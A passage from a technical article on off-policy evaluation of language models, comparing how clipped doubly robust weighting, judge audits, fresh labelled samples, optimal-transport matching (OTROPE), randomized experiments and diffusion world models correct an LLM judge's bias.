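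Landesberg and Narayan's proof of this floor uses the exact weights, and modified weights can go below it, although they write that the floor applies however the weights are stabilized. Equal weights would reduce the part due to label noise to 0.009, but they would introduce bias, which the bound does not include.

To measure coverage, they count the logged responses that are typical of the new model, using the same surprisal limit as in their simulation. By definition 90% of the new model's own responses meet it, so two identical policies should give 90%. They also report the factor by which they estimate that poor coverage and mismatch inflate the standard error:

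| Target policy | Logged responses typical of it | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the logging policy | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Same model, different system prompt | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Model told to be unhelpful | 25.6% | 37.6 |

The policy with the best coverage of the three changed policies has the worst factor. The formula shows how this can happen. Coverage enters as α/√β, which is about 2.1 for the larger model and 1.3 for the changed prompt, so coverage alone at most roughly doubles the standard error. Most of the inflation must come from the mismatch within the typical set, which depends on the same unreliable likelihoods as the weights. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure of weighting mainly to coverage, but by their own figures coverage contributes less than this mismatch.

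They advise against relying on logged data when coverage is below 0.70. They describe this cut-off as calibrated for about 5,000 prompts and a smallest detectable difference of about 0.02, but do not derive it. The bound gives roughly 0.70 if the label noise is about 0.33 and there is no mismatch, which is an optimistic assumption given the factors in the table. The benchmark cannot confirm the cut-off either, because none of its policies has coverage between 49% and 80%, so any cut-off in that range would have sorted them the same way.

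Coverage can be measured even if the old model has been withdrawn, because it needs only the new model's likelihoods. But it reduces each response to a single number, its surprisal per token, which could easily be similar for flattering and plain responses in the running example. About 90% of the log would then count as typical, well above the cut-off, even though flattering responses make up only 1% of the log and clipping at 10 leaves two-thirds of the judge's error.

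### Auditing the judge on the new model's responses

The most direct check is to label a random sample of the new model's responses and average the residuals, which requires no weights or likelihoods. If the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the judge-only estimate is biased for this model, and the average residual is an estimate of the size of that bias.

This is how Landesberg and Narayan found that their calibrated judge overrated the unhelpful model by 0.31, while the other three policies passed. They used a stricter significance level of 1.25% because they were testing four policies. Correcting for the error lowers the unhelpful model's score to about 0.48, far below the others at about 0.75, so the judge had still correctly ranked it last. They recommend withholding the absolute score in such a case.

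In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers and overrated them by 0.065 on average compared with labels from unit tests. The main benchmark used labels from GPT-5, so the audit would have missed any error that GPT-5 shared with the judge.

An audit easily catches an error of 0.31, but it can miss smaller errors with the 50 to 200 labels per policy that Landesberg and Narayan recommend. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.35, as they would in the running example with label noise of 0.3, a 5% test with 50 labels detects the judge's error of 0.12 about two-thirds of the time. It would detect an error of 0.05 only about one time in six with 50 labels, and about half the time with 200. A passed audit should therefore be reported with its confidence interval, which shows how large an error the audit could have missed.

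According to its documentation, *CJE*, the software that accompanies the paper, can now report an audit as inconclusive, or as not checked if nobody has labelled any of the new model's responses. In its worked example, a production model with ten human labels scores 0.786, with an interval from 0.696 to 0.876. A candidate with no labels of its own scores 0.824, with a narrower interval from 0.766 to 0.882. The "not checked" result matters here because the candidate's interval is narrower for leaving out the possibility that the judge errs differently on its responses. Importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates based on logged responses are now available only in an older, frozen release.

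Passing the audit does not clear a clipped doubly robust estimate. Recall the judge that overrates flattering responses by 0.4 and underrates plain ones by 0.17. Its errors cancel over the new model's output, so it passes, yet clipping at 10 makes the corrected estimate 0.08 too high. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals separately in each tenth of the score range to find errors that cancel, which works if the two kinds of response get different scores. For a clipped estimate, an evaluator with likelihoods can measure the remaining bias directly by weighting each of the m audited errors by its uncorrected fraction:

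$$\widehat{\text{bias}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\kappa_j\,(g_j-z_j)$$

In this example, plain responses contribute nothing because their κ is zero, and the expected result is 0.08. With 50 labels and label noise of 0.3, the weighted audit would detect it about nine times in ten.

### Varying the threshold

An evaluator can also compute the estimate at many caps and plot the results, which takes almost no extra computation once the weights are available. In the running example, where the true quality is 0.6, the estimate falls from 0.70 at a cap of 5 to 0.68 at 10 and 0.60 at 30. A slope like this means that the cap is affecting the estimate and that the judge is wrong about the heavily weighted responses. A flat curve does not prove that the judge is right.

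The slope of the curve at any cap c is

$$\frac{d\hat V}{dc}=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,w_i>c}(z_i-g_i)$$

Raising the cap gives every response above it more weight, so the estimate changes at a rate equal to the sum of their residuals divided by n. The curve is flat if those residuals cancel, as they would with an accurate judge, or if the log has no responses above the cap. For example, a log of 100 labels with no flattering response gives an estimate of 0.72 at every cap from 0.71 upwards, and nothing in the plot distinguishes it from a log scored by a perfect judge.

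The evaluator should therefore print, next to the curve, the number of logged responses whose weights exceed each cap. For 1,000 labelled responses of 1,000 tokens each, the log-normal model predicts about ten above a cap of 10 and about one above 100. There is a 92% chance that none exceed 1,000. In that case the curve is flat beyond 1,000, even though 19% of the new model's probability is still uncorrected at that cap.

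Landesberg and Narayan include a related check among their default tests. It raises a warning if their limit on the weights' variance often takes effect, or if changing that limit alters the width of the confidence interval. In their benchmark, the stabilized weights had variances below 0.25, well below the limit of one, so the limit can hardly have affected the final weights. The check would probably have raised no warning about the log-only estimates, even though they ranked the policies no better than guessing.

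## Removing the judge's error without extreme weights

Every correction discussed so far uses labels for the old model's responses, few of which resemble what the new model writes. Other methods avoid sequence weights by using different information, such as new labels, embeddings, a randomized experiment or a simulated environment. Each needs an assumption that good weights would have made unnecessary.

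### Labelling some of the new model's responses

The most direct method is to label a random sample of m of the N fresh responses and add their average residual to the judge's mean:

$$\hat V_{\text{new}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\;+\;\frac1m\sum_{j\in\text{labelled}}\bigl(\tilde z_j-g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\bigr)$$

Landesberg and Narayan use this estimator with calibrated judge scores. The judge's mean is too high by the average judge error on the new model's responses, and the average residual cancels this error in expectation. Both averages are over responses from the same policy, so the formula needs no sequence weight. Response length, hidden reasoning and missing log-probabilities therefore don't matter.

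Let s_g be the standard deviation of the judge's scores and s_r that of the residuals. If scores and residuals are uncorrelated, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_g^2}{N}+\frac{s_r^2}{m}}$$

With s_r = 0.2, 100 labels and many fresh responses, this comes to 0.02. Clipping at 10 left a bias of 0.08 in the running example, four times as much.

New labels also correct the judge far more precisely than the same number of old ones. With noiseless labels, about 24 labels on the new model's responses are as precise as 1,000 old labels with exact, unclipped weights. With label noise of 0.3, about 54 are enough. For 1,000-token responses under the log-normal model, one new label provides as much information as 22,000 old ones if the residuals are pure label noise.

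The mean-residual audit uses this average only as a test. For estimating average quality, it is better to apply the correction whatever the result, because small audits miss most small errors. After a failed audit, Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate the judge, because adding a constant corrects only the mean. That limitation matters for scores of subgroups or single prompts, but not for an overall average.

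The evaluator can sample responses unevenly and use most of the labels where the judge seems least reliable. If response j is labelled with probability e_j, the evaluator computes the correction by dividing each labelled residual by its e_j, adding the results, and dividing the total by N. The weights 1/e_j are known exactly because the evaluator sets the probabilities, and no weight exceeds 20 if every response has at least a 5% chance of selection.

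Landesberg and Narayan also recommend a square-root rule for dividing a budget between labels and judge scores. For the estimator above, minimizing the variance at a fixed cost gives

$$\frac mN=\frac{s_r}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a scored response}}{\text{cost of a label}}}$$

If the two standard deviations are equal and a label costs 16 times as much as a scored response, the best plan is to label a quarter of the responses. If a label costs 400 times as much as a scored response, the best plan is to label a twentieth.

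### Using old and new labels together

Old labels can still help where the models overlap. Clipping leaves a fraction κ = (1 − c/w)₊ of the judge's error on each of the new model's responses, and a few new labels can correct exactly that fraction:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j} g_j+\frac1n\sum_{i}\min(w_i,c)\,(z_i-g_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j\in\text{labelled}}\kappa_j\,(\tilde z_j-g_j)$$

The clipped correction removes the fraction 1 − κ of each error on average and the new labels remove the rest, so the estimate is unbiased if the weights are exact. In the running example, with 1,000 old labels, 100 new ones, label noise of 0.3 and a cap of 10, the combined correction has a standard error of 0.024, against 0.035 with the new labels alone. Matching 0.024 with new labels alone would take more than twice as many of them.

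The gain depends on overlap between the two models and on usable likelihoods from both. At 4,000 tokens, κ is close to one for nearly every response, so the old labels add almost nothing.

### Interval coverage

With raw scores, the intervals around the judge's average had 0% coverage, and calibration alone did not fix them. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the fitted calibration curve as exact, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the sample size and the share of samples with labels. Accounting for the curve's uncertainty raised this to 70–89%.

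Coverage reached about 95% (93% to 99% across conditions) when the estimate included the average labelled residual and the interval came from a bootstrap. The bootstrap draws prompts from the data with replacement, refits the calibration curve, recomputes the estimate and repeats this 2,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Each response's residual uses a curve fitted without that response.

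This is good evidence that the intervals account for sampling noise and calibration error. It is weaker evidence that they remain reliable when the judge fails on a new model, because the coverage figures exclude the unhelpful model, which failed the audit. The protocol also fits the calibration curve to labels on the old model's responses. If the same labels supplied the residuals in these runs, the coverage depended on the judge making similar errors on the old model and the three remaining models.

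### When nobody can label the new responses

Some labels record what happened after a real user received a response, such as whether the user fixed the bug or came back the next month. Collecting these labels for the new model would mean deploying it to users, and the evaluation is meant to inform that decision. Other labels record harm, such as when bad medical advice hurt someone, and an evaluator cannot give people new advice to see whether it hurts them too. In both cases, the evaluator has only the old labels for these outcomes.

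One option is to measure the judge's error rates on the old responses. Suppose labels and judge scores are both pass or fail. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails. If the judge passes a share p of the new model's responses, the corrected pass rate is

$$\hat V=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

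Rogan and Gladen devised this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with their calibrated judge on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The correction was much less precise, with a typical error of 0.061, compared with 0.004 for the calibrated judge.

However, the error-rate correction was more accurate when the calibration and test data had different shares of positive labels. About 51% of the test labels were positive. When the calibration share was 30% or 70%, the calibrated judge was off by 0.14 in either direction, while the error-rate correction stayed within 0.007 on average. This matters because an older, weaker model's log will usually contain a smaller share of good responses than the new model's output.

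The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models, which is false in the running example. Suppose 60% of plain responses and 60% of flattering ones deserve to pass, and the judge grades plain responses correctly but passes every flattering one. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 99% on the old model's responses. It passes 72% of the new model's responses, and the correction lowers this only to 71.7%. The true rate is 60%, so almost all of the judge's 12-point error remains.

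### Matching responses by meaning

Xiang and colleagues replace likelihoods with similarity in meaning. Their method, OTROPE, first scores both sets of responses with the judge. An embedding model then converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Next, OTROPE computes the distance c from every labelled response to every fresh one.

The weights v come from optimal transport, a way of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. Let Γ_ij be the amount of weight that moves from labelled response i to fresh response j. The algorithm solves

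$$\min_{v,\,\Gamma\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=v_i,\qquad\sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1N$$

The weights v are nonnegative and add up to one. The estimate is the judge's mean on the fresh responses plus the weighted sum of the old residuals, with v_i in place of w_i/n.

Every fresh response must receive a weight of 1/N, but each labelled response can supply any amount of weight. The total distance the weight moves is therefore smallest when each 1/N comes from the nearest labelled response, so the method corrects each fresh response with the residual of its closest labelled neighbour. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add an entropy term that spreads the matches over several neighbours and makes the problem easier to solve.

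In the running example, suppose the embedding separates flattering responses from plain ones. Each fresh flattering response then matches a logged flattering one, so flattering responses get 30% of the weight however many the log contains. With noiseless labels, one logged flattering response is enough for the full correction of −0.12. This is an advantage over importance weights, whose correction depends on how many such responses the log contains. But with label noise of 0.3, a single response carrying 30% of the weight adds noise of 0.09. In the 37% of 100-label logs without a flattering response, every match is plain and the estimate stays 0.12 too high.

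### What the embedding must contain

The consistency proof for OTROPE needs two main assumptions. One is overlap, which requires that for anything the new model writes, the old model could have written something arbitrarily close to it in the embedding space. This is much weaker than requiring overlap between exact texts, since two answers can express the same meaning in different words.

The smoothness assumption requires the residual to depend only on the embedding and to change by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. If the weight moves an average distance D from the labelled responses to the new model's distribution, the error in the correction is at most L × D.

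Smoothness fails when the judge's mistake does not show in the embedding. Two answers to an arithmetic question may differ in one digit and have nearly the same embedding, although one is right and the other wrong. A judge that cannot check the arithmetic overrates only the wrong one. If the new model makes more arithmetic mistakes of this kind than the old one, matching by meaning cannot find them. Likewise, if the embedding in the running example reflected the topic but not the flattery, the matches would contain about 1% flattering responses, and the correction would be no better than a plain average of the residuals.

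More labels reduce the error slowly. The theoretical bound shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Xiang and colleagues estimated d at 24 to 29 on their real datasets. With d = 24, halving this part of the bound would take about 17 million times as many labels. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors may fall faster, but it gives little assurance about the error on any particular log.

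Their simulation gave OTROPE an ideal embedding, the exact combination of numbers that determined quality. At the smallest shift between policies, OTROPE's average error was 0.24, compared with 0.96 for the doubly robust estimate with exact weights and 2.03 for the plain average. At the largest shift, its error was 6.2, compared with about 11.4 for the judge alone. The log contained nothing close to the new policy's responses at that shift, so OTROPE matched them to the nearest edge of the log, where the judge's error was smaller than on the new responses.

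### Tests on RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena

The real-data tests estimate how often people prefer a policy's responses to those of rival models. On RewardBench 2, a collection of responses with preference labels, the logged responses came from two Qwen models and a Llama model. On Chatbot Arena they came from Koala 13B, an early open model. Each estimate used 1,400 or 1,600 labelled comparisons. The judge combined five small language models, either by majority vote or through a network trained on the labels. The table gives the average absolute error over ten runs:

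| Judge | Target policy | Plain average of residuals | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained combination | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Trained combination | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Trained combination | GPT-4 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| Trained combination | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Majority vote | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.066 |
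| Majority vote | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| Majority vote | GPT-4 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Majority vote | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.013 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every row. It also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, which had errors from 0.153 to 0.228 when used as a judge without correction. On the mixed target policy, the error was 0.256 with only the method's trained judge, 0.258 with only its matched labels, and 0.071 with both.

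Likelihoods were unavailable, so the doubly robust column uses ratios from a classifier instead of exact sequence weights. Xiang and colleagues did not normalize these ratios, while OTROPE's weights always sum to one, so part of OTROPE's advantage may come from normalization rather than the matching.

The doubly robust estimate had a lower error than OTROPE in one comparison. Xiang and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena tests with TF-IDF, a simple representation based on how often words and word pairs occur. With GPT-4 as the target and a majority vote as the judge, the error was 0.105 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.114 for OTROPE. The two tied at 0.006 on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the trained judge, and OTROPE had the lower error in the other two comparisons.

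Some of Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that OTROPE is sensitive to the choice of representation, although they conclude that it is reasonably robust. In the comparison that OTROPE lost, changing the embedding raised its error from 0.029 to 0.114. In another test, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a majority vote, compressing the original embedding to 64 dimensions instead of 128 raised the error from 0.013 to 0.106, almost the same as the plain average's 0.108. An evaluator without labels on the new model's responses would not know which version to trust.

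The results on RewardBench 2 also varied a great deal between runs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target and a majority vote as the judge, the error averaged 0.088 with a standard deviation of 0.083, even though each run used 1,400 of the 1,408 labelled comparisons. Xiang and colleagues attribute the variation to the use of several models in the old policy. That may make matching harder, but it does not explain why the results differed so much on nearly identical data. The weights may be sensitive to small changes in the data or the optimization.

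To check overlap, they divided the average distance from a fresh response to the nearest logged response by the average distance to the nearest other fresh one. The ratio was 0.98 on Chatbot Arena, which they interpreted as good overlap, and between 5.7 and 5.9 on RewardBench 2, which they interpreted as weak overlap. But the average distance to the nearest logged response was similar on both, about 0.86 and 0.95. Most of the difference in ratios arose from how close the fresh comparisons on RewardBench 2 were to one another, perhaps because the same response appears against several rivals. A ratio near one therefore doesn't guarantee that the nearest logged response is a close match.

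### Logs in which users chose the model

All the methods above that use old labels assume that the average label a response receives doesn't depend on which user asked for it. Usage logs can violate this assumption, because people choose their models. Suppose lenient users rate every response 0.1 higher than strict users do, and make up 80% of the old model's users but half of the whole population. The logged labels are then 0.03 too high on average. A doubly robust estimate would be 0.03 too high even with exact weights, because the weights adjust for what the model wrote and not for who rated it.

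Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to combine such logs with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The other is replay, which means running each model again on saved prompts. Let r(x, y) be the expected label for response y to prompt x in the experiment. Their main theorem is that

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]$$

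Replay supplies the responses, and the experiment provides an unbiased way to score them. A valid comparison doesn't need the usage log, and adding it can only make the estimate more precise.

The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment. For each of these models, the average of its experimental labels is already an unbiased estimate of its average quality. Replay and the log reduce noise and help estimate which model is best for a particular kind of prompt. An evaluator could fit a scorer to all the data, average its scores over replayed responses, and add the scorer's average residual on the model's own experimental responses. This is the labelled-sample estimator again, with users supplying the labels.

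Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of fitting the scorer in a partly simulated test and in benchmarks for summarization and coding. Some methods did not use the log, some used it to learn a compact description of responses, and others used its ratings directly. No method was best in every setting, and the results depended mainly on how many experimental labels were available and how well patterns in the log matched the quality being measured.

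A scorer that relies on the log's ratings can be biased by the users' self-selection, and one fitted to a small experiment alone will be noisy. The theorem also requires that a user's hidden traits affect the response only through the saved prompt. That is plausible for single questions but fails in longer conversations, where the user's reactions shape what the model writes next. Evaluating a model that was not in the experiment brings back the overlap problem, since the scorer must extrapolate to responses unlike any in its training data.

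### Simulating the environment for an agent

Labels and weights are both harder to use for agents, which act over many turns by browsing websites or running code. Running a new agent can be expensive or cause irreversible damage, and its importance weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weights with a world model, a learned simulator of how the environment responds.

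The simulator is a diffusion model trained on logged episodes. It starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a compressed version of the next observation, such as a web page. The new agent reads this observation and chooses an action, the simulator generates the next observation, and so on. A separate network predicts the reward at each step. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated episodes.

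Given the history h and the latest action a, the simulator draws the next observation o from

$$q(o\mid h,a)\;\propto\;p(o\mid h)\;p(a\mid o,h)^{\omega}\;C(o)^{\eta}$$

When ω = 1, the first two factors together give the simulator's ordinary prediction of what follows the action. The factor C favours observations after which the new agent's later actions are likely, and η controls its strength. Liu and colleagues include C to steer the simulation towards the new agent's behaviour.

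They report that the method ranked agents correctly on a range of multi-turn tasks and outperformed standard off-policy estimates. Correct rankings do not require accurate scores, since an error that affects all agents equally leaves their order unchanged.

The simulator can inherit several errors from the log. Liu and colleagues generate each observation as a whole so that early mistakes in a page don't corrupt the rest of it, but they acknowledge that errors can still carry over from one step to the next. If each step had an independent 2% chance of a serious mistake, about a third of 20-step episodes would contain at least one. The reward network is a judge trained on the old agents' episodes, and no labelled residuals correct its errors on the new agent's episodes.

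The factor C may add its own bias. In a real environment, the page that follows a search depends on the history and the search, not on which agent will read it. Favouring pages that suit the new agent could make the simulated task easier than the real one.

### Comparing the options

The table lists what each method requires and the error that can remain even with a large sample:

| Method | Labels | Likelihoods | Bias that can remain |
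|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped doubly robust estimate | Old model's responses | Both models | Judge's error on responses with weights above the cap |
| Labelled sample of fresh responses | New model's responses | None | None, if the sample is random and the labels measure the right thing |
| Clipped estimate plus new labels | Both models' responses | Both models | None with exact weights; otherwise errors in the weights |
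| Error-rate correction | Old model's responses | None | Differences in the judge's error rates between models |
| OTROPE | Old model's responses | None | Judge errors that the embedding misses, and new responses far from the log |
| Randomized experiment with replay | Users' ratings of each model in the experiment | None | Errors in the fitted scorer, and hidden user traits that affect the responses |
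| World model for agents | Rewards in old episodes | New agent only, including gradients | Errors in the simulated environment and the predicted rewards |
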